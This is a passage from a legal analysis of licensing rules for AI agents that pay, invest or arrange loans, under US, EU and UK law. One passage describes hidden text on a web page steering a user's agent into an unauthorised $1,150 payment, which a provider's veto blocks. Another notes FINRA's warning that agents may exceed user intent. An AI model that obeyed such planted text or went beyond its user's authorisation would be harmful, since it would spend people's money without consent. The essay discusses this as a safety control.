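FinCEN (2019) explained how these definitions apply to crypto businesses and said it was consolidating existing rules, not adding new ones. For wallets, the agency considers who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the value.

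A company that runs a hosted wallet is a money transmitter, but a person who pays for her own purchases from a self-custody wallet is not. Covington's *FinCEN Issues Guidance to Synthesize Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currency* (2019) explains that FinCEN does not treat a company as a money transmitter if it only supplies a second key, which a transaction needs in addition to the owner's. The company becomes a money transmitter, whatever it calls itself, if it keeps the customer's value as an entry in its own accounts or has total independent control of it.

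FinCEN also treats the owner-operator of a crypto kiosk, a machine that exchanges cash for tokens, as a money transmitter, even though no employee handles the exchange. It applies the same reasoning to decentralised applications, which are programs on a blockchain. If such a program accepts and transmits value, the definition of a money transmitter can cover the program, its operators or both. Anyone who uses the program to transmit other people's money is also a money transmitter, but a developer who only writes it is not.

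This reasoning fits AI agents well. If a company runs an agent that collects money from customers and pays their bills, the company is the transmitter, even if its staff know little about each payment. If Ana runs an agent that spends only her own money, nobody is transmitting money for anybody else. But FinCEN wrote the guidance before such agents existed, and it doesn't specify who has "total independent control" when software holds the key and a company can rewrite the software's instructions.

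### State licences

Registering with FinCEN is fairly simple, but nearly every state also requires a licence, and a company with customers across the country may need dozens. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, published the Money Transmission Modernization Act in 2021 to make these laws more alike. More than half the states have since enacted all or part of it.

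Under the model act, a company needs a licence if it issues or sells stored value, or receives money for transmission. Receiving money for transmission means taking in money or monetary value in the United States to send it on, within the country or abroad, electronically or otherwise. The definition excludes companies that only provide online services or network access. A licensed company must have a minimum net worth, post a bond that customers can claim against, and hold safe assets worth at least as much as it owes customers.

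The act's agent-of-payee exemption covers a company that collects money for a seller. It has three conditions:

1. The seller has appointed the company in writing to collect payments.
2. The seller tells the public that the company accepts payments on its behalf.
3. The customer's debt ends as soon as the company receives the money.

If the company then goes bankrupt, the seller bears the loss and the customer still gets her goods. Ana's provider would need such an agreement with every airline its agent might choose. Without one, Ana could pay the provider $1,150 and still owe the airline for the ticket if the provider went bankrupt before paying the airline.

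State crypto rules are stricter about shared keys than FinCEN's rules are. The model act's optional chapter on virtual currency defines control as the power to "execute unilaterally or prevent indefinitely" a transaction. California's statute on crypto businesses, whose licensing requirement was due to start in July 2026, uses much the same wording. A company may therefore control a customer's tokens if it can indefinitely stop her from sending them, even if it can't send them itself.

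### Unlicensed transmission as a crime

Under section 1960 of the federal criminal code, knowingly running an unlicensed money transmitting business carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove the offence by showing any of three things: the business operated without a licence in a state where that is a crime, even if the defendant didn't know it needed one; it failed to register with FinCEN; or it moved money the defendant knew came from crime or was meant to promote it. Holding a licence is no defence in the third case.

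Section 1960 describes money transmitting as transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and doesn't mention accepting the money first. Prosecutors have used this wording against two services that never held their users' keys.

Tornado Cash let people deposit crypto in a pool run by code on a blockchain and later withdraw the same amount to a fresh address, which hid the link between the deposit and the withdrawal. Its founders could not take money out of the pools. The service moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*. In 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case against founder Roman Storm, ruling that section 1960 does not require control over the funds. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped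 the failure-to-register part of the charge and relied on his knowledge that the service moved criminal money.

A jury convicted Storm of conspiracy under section 1960 in August 2025 but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge set the retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027 and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance, noted that he must still be sentenced on the conviction whatever happens at the retrial.

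The founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, gave users a self-custody wallet and ran a service that coordinated bitcoin swaps among them. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* reports that both admitted conspiring to run a money transmitting business that they knew moved criminal proceeds. In November 2025 Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) says that more than $2 billion in bitcoin passed through the services, including over $237 million of criminal proceeds, and that the founders earned more than $6 million in fees.

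The founders also looked for criminal customers. Hill recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to a user who wanted to "clean dirty BTC", and Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". An ordinary agent provider does nothing like this. But defence lawyers revealed in 2025 that FinCEN staff had told prosecutors before they brought charges that Samourai's lack of custody strongly suggested it was not a money services business. The founders still went to prison, so a software company can't treat FinCEN's view as a complete defence.

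Neither case produced an appeals court ruling on whether transmission requires control. A guilty plea doesn't resolve that question for other defendants, and Judge Failla's ruling doesn't bind other judges. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer, but according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the opinion was about the trial's location and the forensic evidence. Bitcoin Fog also took deposits from its users, so it was more like a hosted wallet.

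The Justice Department has narrowed its use of section 1960. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who then led its criminal division, said prosecutors would no longer bring licensing or registration charges in digital asset cases without evidence that the defendant knew the specific requirement and wilfully broke it. He added that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not be held responsible for other people's misuse, as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. This policy helps honest companies now, but it is not law. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could still charge a company for what it does today.

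### Four ways to build an agent

Suppose Ana's provider wants to avoid becoming a money transmitter. Its position depends on which of four designs it chooses.

If the agent pays only with a token that a card network issued, the money goes from Ana's bank to the airline's. The provider never receives it, so it needs no licence to transmit money. It loses this advantage if it charges Ana's card itself and pays the seller afterwards, as it might when a shop doesn't accept agents' tokens.

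**Balance held by a licensed partner.** Ana pays $1,200 to a bank or licensed money transmitter, and the agent tells that company whom to pay. The partner has the main duties. Under the model state act, the provider can act as the partner's "authorised delegate" without its own licence, and the partner is responsible for the provider's actions. If the partner isn't a bank, the provider must also check which of them has to register under the federal prepaid rules, since the provider may be the one that sets the terms and orders freezes.

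A licensed partner doesn't remove the risk to Ana's money. In 2024 Synapse, a company that kept records between consumer apps and their partner banks, went bankrupt. Although the banks were licensed, nobody could reliably tell how much of the money belonged to each customer. More than 100,000 people lost access to their money, and the court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing.

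**Shared keys with a provider veto.** Ana's agent holds one key to a stablecoin wallet and the provider holds another. Every payment needs both keys, so the provider can refuse a payment but can't make one alone. FinCEN's guidance suggests the provider isn't a money transmitter, but it probably needs a licence in a state that uses the "prevent indefinitely" test.

An AI agent can't own tokens or hold a licence, so when only the user's agent holds the keys, the wallet's legal status depends on who controls the computer the agent runs on. If it runs on the user's laptop, the user has a self-custody wallet and the provider has only sold software. If it runs on the provider's servers, the provider can probably copy the keys and use them, which makes the wallet hosted in practice.

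Some providers keep the key in secure hardware that even their own engineers can't read. That prevents copying, but an engineer who can change the agent's instructions could still make it send Ana's tokens anywhere. A regulator could reasonably call this total independent control. The provider could more plausibly deny having that control if the hardware refused any payment outside limits that only Ana could change.

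### When a safety control becomes a reason to license

The provider's veto in the shared-key design can stop a theft. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads Ana's agent to attempt a $1,150 payment to a stranger. The provider's fraud system detects that the payment exceeds her $400 limit and withholds the provider's key. Without the veto, Ana would lose the tokens. But the veto may also bring the provider under a state licensing law, so the provider's cheapest legal strategy may be to give it up.

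The state rule treats a company that can only freeze a customer's money like one that can steal it. There is a good reason for this. A company that can block withdrawals forever can make demands before it releases a customer's savings, and if it goes bankrupt or loses its key, she may never get them back. Licensing is meant to reduce such dangers.

Congress has considered similar tests. Under the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a broad crypto bill, whether a trading protocol is "non-decentralized" would depend partly on whether someone can alter or censor its operations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026). Limited emergency measures against cyberattacks would not count as coordinated control if they are transparent, defined in advance and not dominated by one actor. Stablecoin issuers and digital asset service providers acting in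 good faith could also place short holds on suspicious transactions without facing private lawsuits. But those holds would not change a firm's other legal duties, so they would not resolve whether a veto requires a licence.

A provider can design its service to reduce the problem. It could make each hold expire after a day, so that it can delay a payment but not "prevent" it "indefinitely". It could use three keys, any two of which can approve a payment, and give Ana two of them. Or it could keep the power to switch off its own agent while Ana keeps a separate key that always lets her move her tokens. Each option has a drawback. For example, a thief can wait out a one-day hold, and a thief who steals both of Ana's keys can bypass the provider.

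A better rule would depend on whether a company can send the customer's money without her approval. A company that can only block transfers could then have lighter duties, such as explaining its refusals and giving the customer a way to recover her tokens if it closes. States could make this change without weakening the rules for hosted wallets.

### Stablecoin firms under the GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 regulates US companies that issue stablecoins for payments. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. An issuer needs approval as a bank's subsidiary, a federally licensed company or, if it has no more than $10 billion in stablecoins outstanding, a company under state supervision. It must hold at least one dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of stablecoins. It can't pay holders interest, and it must be able to freeze stablecoins when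 it receives a lawful order.

An agent provider that uses someone else's stablecoin isn't an issuer. If it created its own dollar token for agents to spend, designed it for payments and promised to redeem it for a fixed amount of money, it would need approval, even if it called the tokens "credits".

The Act also covers companies that hold stablecoins, or the private keys to them, for customers. These companies must be supervised by a banking or market regulator, treat the tokens as the customers' property and keep them separate from their own assets. If the company holding Ana's tokens failed, its creditors could not ordinarily take them. The Act exempts companies that only provide hardware or software for customers to hold their own stablecoins or keys. It doesn't specifically address an AI model that uses the customer's key on a company's server, and it doesn't replace the federal and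 state rules on money transmission.

### European and British rules

The EU regulates electronic money (e-money) separately from crypto-assets. If a company takes €400 from Ana and gives her a balance that she can spend at other businesses, it is usually issuing e-money. It then needs a licence and €350,000 in initial capital, and it must protect customers' money and redeem the balance at face value. A company that only provides technical support for payments, and never holds the money, doesn't need a payment licence.

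EU law also has an exemption that may suit shopping agents better than anything in US law. PSD2 excludes payments through a commercial agent authorised to negotiate or conclude a purchase on behalf of only the payer or only the payee. A provider might therefore hold Ana's €400 for a flight without a payment licence if it openly acted as her legal agent and accepted that role in its contract. It would still face the argument that a service for millions of customers is too unlike the commercial agents that legislators had in mind.

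Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a company needs authorisation to keep customers' crypto-assets. MiCA defines custody as safekeeping or controlling the assets or the means of access to them, such as private keys. Its recitals exclude makers of non-custodial wallets, so a company that only sells Ana such a wallet doesn't need authorisation. A company that runs her agent and keeps the key on its own servers probably does. A company holding a second key that can only block transactions is harder to classify, because MiCA doesn't specify how much control counts as custody.

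A stablecoin tied to one official currency counts as both a crypto-asset and e-money in the EU. The European Banking Authority has concluded that a firm transferring such tokens for customers may also be providing a payment service. A company whose agents spend euro stablecoins might therefore need separate authorisations for custody and payments.

The UK kept the EU's e-money rules after Brexit, along with the exemptions for technical services and commercial agents. Since May 2026 the FCA has required payment and e-money firms to check and report more often that they hold enough money to cover customers' balances. Companies that hold customers' crypto keys must currently register under the money laundering rules, and a full licensing regime starts on 25 October 2027. Under that regime, a company has custody if it has the means to bring about a transfer, so a provider that can only block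 payments should be outside it.

The table shows whether the provider itself is likely to need a licence or registration to hold or transmit the money.

| Design | FinCEN | US states | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card token only | No | No | Usually no | Usually no |
| Balance held by a licensed partner | Perhaps, under the prepaid rules | Usually no, if it is the partner's delegate | Usually registration as the partner's agent, if it provides payment services | The same as in the EU |
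| Shared keys with a provider veto | Probably no | Yes in some states | Unsettled | Probably no under the 2027 regime |
| Agent holds the keys on the user's computer | No | No | No | No |
| Agent holds the keys on the provider's servers | Probably yes | Probably yes, where crypto is covered | Probably yes | Probably yes |

### Whom should the firm identify?

A licensed firm must verify its customer's identity. When an AI agent pays, the customer is the person or company that opened the account, because software has no legal identity to check. The firm can identify an account holder once and let her agent make a thousand payments. But that check doesn't show whether the agent is still following her instructions, or whether a thief has stolen its key and is making payments in her name.

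Existing thresholds also suit agents poorly. In the United States, a money transmitter must pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more, a threshold far above most agents' payments. EU rules require crypto firms to send such details with transfers of any size, so sending the details for a two-cent payment could cost more than the payment itself. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from her own self-custody wallet, the firm must also check that she controls it.

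Agents can make it harder for a firm to spot suspicious payments after the identity check. Criminals often split a large sum into many small payments to avoid attention, and an agent that legitimately buys data all day produces a similar pattern. The firm could tell the two apart more easily if it knew which payments came from an agent, what the agent was allowed to do and which customer's money it was spending. A company that funds thousands of agents from one treasury should therefore keep a separate record for each customer.

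When a self-custody wallet pays a shop directly, there may be no firm that has to make these checks, because the shop sells goods and isn't a financial institution. US sanctions still apply to both sides, and a user whose agent pays a sanctioned address can be liable even if she knew nothing about it. The Clarity Act would let the Treasury issue guidance on self-custody wallets, but the guidance generally could not require a firm to collect personal information about someone who controls a wallet but is neither the firm's customer nor the other party to the transaction.

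### Should self-custody software stay outside the licence?

Supporters of self-custody want Congress to write FinCEN's distinction into law. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a bill to do this, the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would not treat developers or providers as money transmitting businesses under the Bank Secrecy Act or section 1960 if they lack the legal right, or the "unilateral and independent ability", to control, initiate or carry out transactions with users' assets. It would also bar states from requiring them to register under similar rules merely because they published software or helped customers keep their own assets.

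Their best argument is that programmers deserve fair warning, so one who reads FinCEN's guidance should not face prison because a prosecutor prefers a wider reading of another statute. A software author also can't identify strangers who copy her code, or stop transactions from a wallet whose keys she doesn't have. Coin Center's *The BRCA survived CLARITY's markup. Do not give it up now* supports a line between those who can alter a protocol or restrict access to it and those who can't. That line makes sense for published code, but it would count a safety veto against the company that offers one.

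The counterargument is that a licence not only protects customers from losing their money but also makes somebody check who they are and report suspicious payments. Samourai's customers didn't need protection from Samourai, but the victims of the crimes behind $237 million did. If no company in a payment has these duties, investigators have to wait until the tokens reach an exchange. The Block reports that some law enforcement groups have warned that the proposed protection could hinder investigations. Agents could make this worse, because a criminal could use hundreds of them to move money through new wallets faster than a person could.

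Self-custody advocates could respond that investigators can trace payments on a public blockchain and ask issuers to freeze stablecoins. But an address doesn't reveal its owner's name, and a thief may exchange the stablecoins before the issuer freezes them.

The senators' bill became part of the Clarity Act, which failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026. The vote was 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The Act was still awaiting further action on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026).

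Even if the bill passed, it would be unclear whether it covers a provider that runs an AI agent on its own servers. A provider that can rewrite the agent's instructions has the ability the bill describes, even if it never uses it. But the provider might argue that it never initiates a payment, because the model decides how to follow the provider's and the user's instructions. Congress should count the power to redirect an agent as the power to initiate its payments. A company that can spend its customers' money would then need a licence, while a programmer who publishes an agent for people to run on their own computers would still not need one.

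Section 1960 would still apply to a licensed company that knowingly moved criminal money. This adds a difficulty for providers that review their agents' payments, because they are more likely to notice a customer's crimes. Choosing not to look is a poor defence, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A provider that finds signs of crime should stop serving the customer and keep its records, and a registered money transmitter may also have to report what it found to FinCEN.

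## When an agent invests or borrows for someone

An agent provider may need a licence for what its agent does with a customer's money, even if the provider never holds that money. Suppose Ana has $10,000 in a brokerage account and asks her agent to invest it. The broker holds the money throughout, but if the agent recommends shares to her or buys them for her, the provider may be an investment adviser. If the agent finds her a loan, the provider may be a credit broker.

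### American advisers and brokers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person or company in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Software can't be an adviser, so the Act can only apply to a company behind it. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says this could be the developer, the platform that deploys the agent or the firm that licenses it to users. It predicts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, will decide case by case.

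SEC staff interpret "compensation" broadly, so an ordinary subscription to an AI assistant might count. In a 1987 release, they also said that a person is in the business of advising if they give specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions. If a general-purpose assistant discusses particular shares with thousands of people a day, those occasions would be hard to describe as rare. Its maker could argue that it sells software rather than advice, and no court seems to have ruled on this.

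An adviser has discretionary authority if it can decide what to buy and sell without asking the client each time. Discretion makes an adviser's legal position clearer, but the Act can still apply without it. A company that only recommends trades and waits for Ana to approve them is still advising her. Advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties and must advise in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest.

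Brokers can give some advice without registering as advisers, as long as it is solely incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. In 2019 the SEC said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not incidental, but that narrow discretion, such as choosing the time or price of an order, can be.

A broker is anyone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Courts consider whether a company recommends investments, handles customers' assets, negotiates for them or earns a fee on each trade. In 2024 Judge Failla dismissed a claim that the crypto exchange Coinbase had acted as an unregistered broker through its self-custody wallet. The wallet compared prices and let users send orders to decentralised exchanges for a 1% fee, but the users chose the trades. An agent that chooses the trades does more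 than the wallet did. According to LexBlog, the broker definition is unsettled for companies that license such systems or connect them to a market.

Futures and other derivatives fall under a separate statute and regulator. A company that advises others, for compensation or profit, on trading them is a commodity trading adviser and must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) unless an exemption applies.

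### European and British tests

EU law regulates investment advice only when it is a personal recommendation. This means that the firm recommends a transaction in a particular financial instrument, and either presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. For example, "Given your pension, buy 20 shares of this company" is a personal recommendation, while "Technology shares look cheap" is not.

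Portfolio management means managing a client's investments with discretion, under a mandate from the client. It needs its own permission, and so does receiving a client's orders and passing them to a broker. An agent might pass on orders this way even if Ana made every decision herself.

The UK has similar categories, but it defines regulated advice more broadly for companies without a licence, which technology companies may not expect. Most licensed firms give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. An unlicensed company acting by way of business gives regulated advice whenever it advises on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. British law separately regulates "arranging deals in investments", but excludes companies that only provide a means of communication.

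The four cases below differ in who runs the agent and whose money it trades. The table shows the likely result in each.

| Case | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana runs her own agent | Ana needs no licence | Ana needs no licence | Ana needs no licence |
| A company sells everyone the same software | Often no licence, if the advice is impersonal and buyers place their own trades | No licence for general recommendations; perhaps one if trades are automatic | Perhaps a licence, because of the wider definition of advice |
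| A company's agent trades each client's account | Investment adviser | Portfolio manager | Investment manager |
| An agent pools several people's money | Usually a sale of securities, and often a regulated fund | Usually a fund with a licensed or registered manager | Usually a collective investment scheme with a licensed operator |

### Ana runs her own agent

Ana installs an agent on her laptop, writes its instructions and connects it to her brokerage account. She needs no licence because she is investing her own money and advising nobody. She still wouldn't need one if she ran the agent for her mother without payment. If she charged ten friends for the same service, she would be in the business of advising them.

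The company that makes the underlying AI model is harder to classify. If Ana writes "buy $100 of this fund on the first of each month", the model only carries out her decision. If she writes "make me some money", the model chooses the investments. She configured the agent in both cases, but in the second it is hard to say she made the investment decision.

### A company sells everyone the same software

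Suppose a company charges $30 a month for a program that gives every customer the same list of shares. The company might rely on the Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after his criminal convictions, but he went on selling investment newsletters. The Court let him continue because the newsletters gave impersonal advice that was not written for any subscriber's portfolio. They also offered genuine commentary instead of promoting particular shares for a hidden interest, and came out on a regular schedule rather than in response to market events.

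An AI agent fits this exclusion poorly. The exclusion protects Lowe's newsletter because every subscriber received the same text. A company can sell identical software to a million people and still give each of them different advice based on their holdings, income and plans. An agent that reads Ana's portfolio before recommending a share is closer to a personal adviser, even if no employee knows who she is.

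An agent that trades automatically is even less like a newsletter. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold a program that generated signals for trading currency futures and told customers to follow them without second-guessing. A federal appeals court held that the company had to register as a commodity trading adviser. The constitutional protection for publishers did not exempt the company, because customers were meant to follow the signals mechanically instead of weighing them.

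The CFTC has since exempted advisers that neither tailor their advice nor direct customers' accounts. An adviser directs an account if it has authority to trade without the client's specific permission. A seller whose program runs on the customer's computer might therefore be exempt, but one whose servers send the orders probably would not be.

European regulators reached a similar position on copy trading, in which a customer's account automatically repeats someone else's trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, treats this as portfolio management if the customer does nothing before each trade. By the same logic, a company that runs one trading agent for thousands of customers would be managing all their portfolios, even if it made the same trades for all of them.

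### A company's agent trades each client's account

The easiest case is an agent that invests a customer's money at its own discretion. Ana signs up with a provider, answers questions about her finances and lets its agent trade her $10,000. The provider charges 0.5% a year. In the US, the provider is an investment adviser, as the automated services known as robo-advisers have been for years. An adviser that works only through an interactive website can generally register with the SEC regardless of size, so a new company doesn't have to register state by state.

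The provider's duties then apply to the agent's work. The provider must have a reasonable understanding of Ana's finances before the agent trades, and must tell her if it earns more when the agent chooses certain funds. A clause in which she accepts all the risk wouldn't remove these duties, because the Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with it.

In the EU, the provider would need at least €75,000 in capital, even if it held no client money, and would have to check that its trading suited each client. The equivalent UK minimum is £75,000.

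If an American provider's agent makes identical trades in ten thousand accounts, the accounts together may look like an unregistered fund. An SEC rule protects the provider if it manages each account according to that client's circumstances, contacts the client at least once a year and lets them impose reasonable restrictions. AI agents could make this easier, since they can follow an instruction such as "no tobacco companies" at almost no cost. But tailoring accounts to each client also confirms that the provider is an adviser.

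### An agent pools several people's money

Suppose Ana and 40 other people each send $1,000 in stablecoins to one wallet. An organiser's agent trades the $41,000, and the contributors share any gains or losses in proportion to what they put in. Each person has bought an interest in the pool, and that interest may itself be a security.

The test comes from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). Howey sold strips of Florida orange grove to people who mostly had no plans to farm them. An affiliated company tended the trees, sold the fruit and paid the owners a share of the profit. The Supreme Court held that this was an investment contract, which is a type of security. It has four elements, and the pool seems to meet all of them:

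1. **An investment of money.** Each member put in $1,000. Crypto counts as money for this purpose.
2. **A common enterprise.** The members' money is mixed together, and they gain or lose in proportion.
3. **An expectation of profit.** Nobody joined for any other reason.
4. **The efforts of others.** The members rely on someone else to trade well.

The organiser chose the model, wrote its instructions and keeps it running, so they would have a weak case for disputing the last element on the grounds that the "others" must be people and that software made the trades. In 2017 the SEC rejected a comparable defence in its report on The DAO, an investment pool run partly by blockchain code. The SEC found that investors had relied on the founders and on the people who screened proposals. The organiser's case would be stronger if they had published the agent and had no further role, or if all 41 members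 helped to choose its trades. An investment club in which every member takes an active part usually doesn't issue securities.

If the interests are securities, the organiser must register their sale or find an exemption. If the pool mainly invests in securities, it may also be an investment company, which would need a board and would face limits on borrowing. A fund with no more than 100 owners can avoid most of these requirements if it isn't offered to the public, so Ana's pool could qualify if the organiser found its members privately. A pool that held only bitcoin wouldn't normally be an investment company, but its interests could still be securities under *Howey*. If a pool traded futures, the organiser could have to register as a commodity pool operator.

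The test in European law is whether someone raised capital from several investors to invest it under a defined policy for their benefit. The British definition of a collective investment scheme depends partly on whether members have day-to-day control, which is hard to claim when an agent does the trading.

These rules still apply if the fund is listed on an exchange. Singh (2026), in *The Agentic ETF*, imagines exchange-traded funds that AI agents manage from start to finish, and estimates that they could hold between $210 billion and $2.1 trillion by 2030. Singh gets those figures by assuming that agents will run 5% to 50% of actively managed funds. Singh, whose company sells software for such agents, accepts that the funds would fall under existing regulation and have to disclose how the agent works. Singh also argues that trading must stop automatically when the agent's record of its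 holdings disagrees with the broker's.

Fraud is a good reason for regulators to keep pools under these rules. Mirror Trading International took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from investors, including about 23,000 Americans, by promising that a trading bot would multiply it. According to the CFTC, the founder misappropriated almost all the money. Members of a pool can't check its trades the way Ana can check her own brokerage account, so they need someone independent to confirm that the assets exist.

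### How brokers classify the agents they admit

Brokers that allow AI agents have mostly described them as the customer's tools. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, launched its agent trading product on 27 May 2026. In its *Agentic Trading overview*, Robinhood describes the account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". An outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one. By default, the customer must approve each trade, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*.

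The "self-directed" label matters because a broker's duty to act in a retail customer's best interest applies when the broker makes a recommendation, and a customer who decides alone receives none. Yet Robinhood (2026) says in its launch notice that the product differs from "traditional self-directed investing" because an agent may place orders without the customer's input.

Two of Robinhood's examples illustrate the problem. In one, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% or more in a day. She has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger, so the trade is clearly her decision. In the other, she asks the agent to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. The agent then picks the companies, so Robinhood's label describes who bears the loss more accurately than who made the decision.

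The broker Public similarly calls its Agentic Brokerage a conversational tool for entering "self-directed, recurring transactions", and says in a press release that the output is not investment advice. This is convincing if the customer writes the rule and the software only translates it into orders. According to Finance Magnates' *Trim Banks If Fed Cuts Rates*, the group also has a registered adviser, Public Advisors, and a separate brokerage company. It could therefore offer a more active agent through the adviser.

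Coinbase already separates the two roles. In June 2026 it launched an AI adviser through a subsidiary registered with both the SEC and the CFTC. It also let outside agents trade from a separate sub-account within limits set by the user, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), a summary for retail clients, confirms that the subsidiary provides advice but not brokerage. Pratt notes in *The AI Adviser Paradox* that the AI adviser has no discretion over trades. Coinbase's registered adviser therefore only recommends trades, while outside agents can make trades on its platform without Coinbase accepting an adviser's duties for them.

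The distinction is defensible for Coinbase, which doesn't design or choose the outside agent. It leaves open whether the outside agent's provider should register.

A broker that supplies its own agent has a weaker case for calling it a tool. Robinhood tested one with its employees under the terms in its *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release document that may differ from what customers later signed. The agent ran on an Anthropic model, kept a memory of each user's holdings to personalise its behaviour, and could run automated tasks as often as every minute. The agreement nevertheless said the agent was "not an investment adviser". Robinhood's *Cortex Assistant Disclosure* has a similar heading about a chat assistant that can start transactions. Personalisation takes such an agent outside *Lowe*, and broad discretion would take it outside the brokers' exclusion. Robinhood also owns a registered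 adviser, so offering the agent through that company would be safest.

### What regulators have said about agents

The SEC has not settled when an AI agent or its developer must register as a broker, dealer or adviser. Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised the question in a letter to its chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June 2026 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces her broker's duties, and whether many agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way. They wanted answers by 31 July, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published any.

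The letter urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and advisers use with investors. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025. SEC Chairman Atkins prefers a lighter approach. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he praised how the SEC handled electronic trading systems in the 1990s, when it issued individual letters for several years and then let the systems register as brokers instead of full stock exchanges. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that he is considering rules on how the broker definition applies to software for trading on blockchains. Those rules could help a company that builds a trading screen, but an agent that picks investments would still raise the question of whether it is giving investment advice.

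FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and make decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, but it doesn't regulate AI developers that aren't brokers.

ESMA told investment firms in 2024 that their duties to clients stay the same when they use AI. In 2025 it warned consumers that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised to give investment advice. The warning doesn't settle whether the companies offering these tools should be authorised.

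The UK's FCA has been clearer about agents that act for customers than about assistants that only answer questions. Albu reports that the FCA warned in November that agents that arrange loans or invest may need a licence, and that it expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, backed by safeguards in how the product works. Disclaimers can stop customers from relying on bad answers, but they don't exempt a regulated activity from regulation.

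### An agent that picks a loan

Suppose Ana needs $5,000 for a new roof. Her agent compares lenders, fills in an application and recommends a loan. In the US, the company that provides the agent is probably not a creditor under the Truth in Lending Act, because the term means the company Ana first owes the debt to. The lender must disclose the annual percentage rate, the finance charge and the total of her payments before she is bound by the loan. Many states separately license loan brokers.

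The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. For the purposes of that ban, Regulation B, which implements the Act, treats anyone who regularly refers applicants to lenders or selects lenders for them as a creditor. An agent provider that does this as a business is therefore covered even if it lends nothing. If its model sent women to more expensive lenders than men with the same finances, the provider could be liable. It is less certain whether the Act also covers neutral practices that have unequal results, and the CFPB proposed in November 2025 that it should not.

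A lender that refuses Ana must normally tell her within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The provider doesn't share this duty if it only selects lenders, but it does if it regularly takes part in the credit decision or sets the terms.

Ana could easily miss these notices. If the agent applies to ten lenders and she accepts one loan, the other nine generally don't have to explain their decisions. If all ten refuse, each must give notice but may send it through the agent. If the agent deletes the notices as routine messages, Ana wouldn't learn that, for example, a mistake on her credit report caused all ten refusals. Repeated applications can also lower her credit score, so a careful provider would ask lenders for quotes that don't affect it.

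The agent may also favour whichever lender pays the provider most. In 2024 the CFPB warned that comparison services that steer customers this way could be breaking the law, but it withdrew the guidance the following year. An investment adviser with the same conflict would at least have to disclose it.

In the UK the provider is likely to need permission as a credit broker. Credit broking includes introducing a person to a lender, presenting loan agreements and helping with the paperwork. Doing this without permission is a criminal offence, according to *Regulatory overview*, the documentation for a demonstration of a lending agent. A lender that makes a loan through an unauthorised broker may also be unable to enforce the agreement unless the FCA allows it. British lenders therefore have a stronger motive than American ones to find out who runs the agent that sends them an application.

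The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Under it, a company is a credit intermediary if it is paid to present credit agreements to consumers, help them with the preparatory work or sign agreements for a lender. Member states must generally register and supervise these companies. If a lender assesses Ana automatically, she can ask for a human to explain and review the decision. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for credit-scoring systems.

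### An agent that opens an instalment plan or lends

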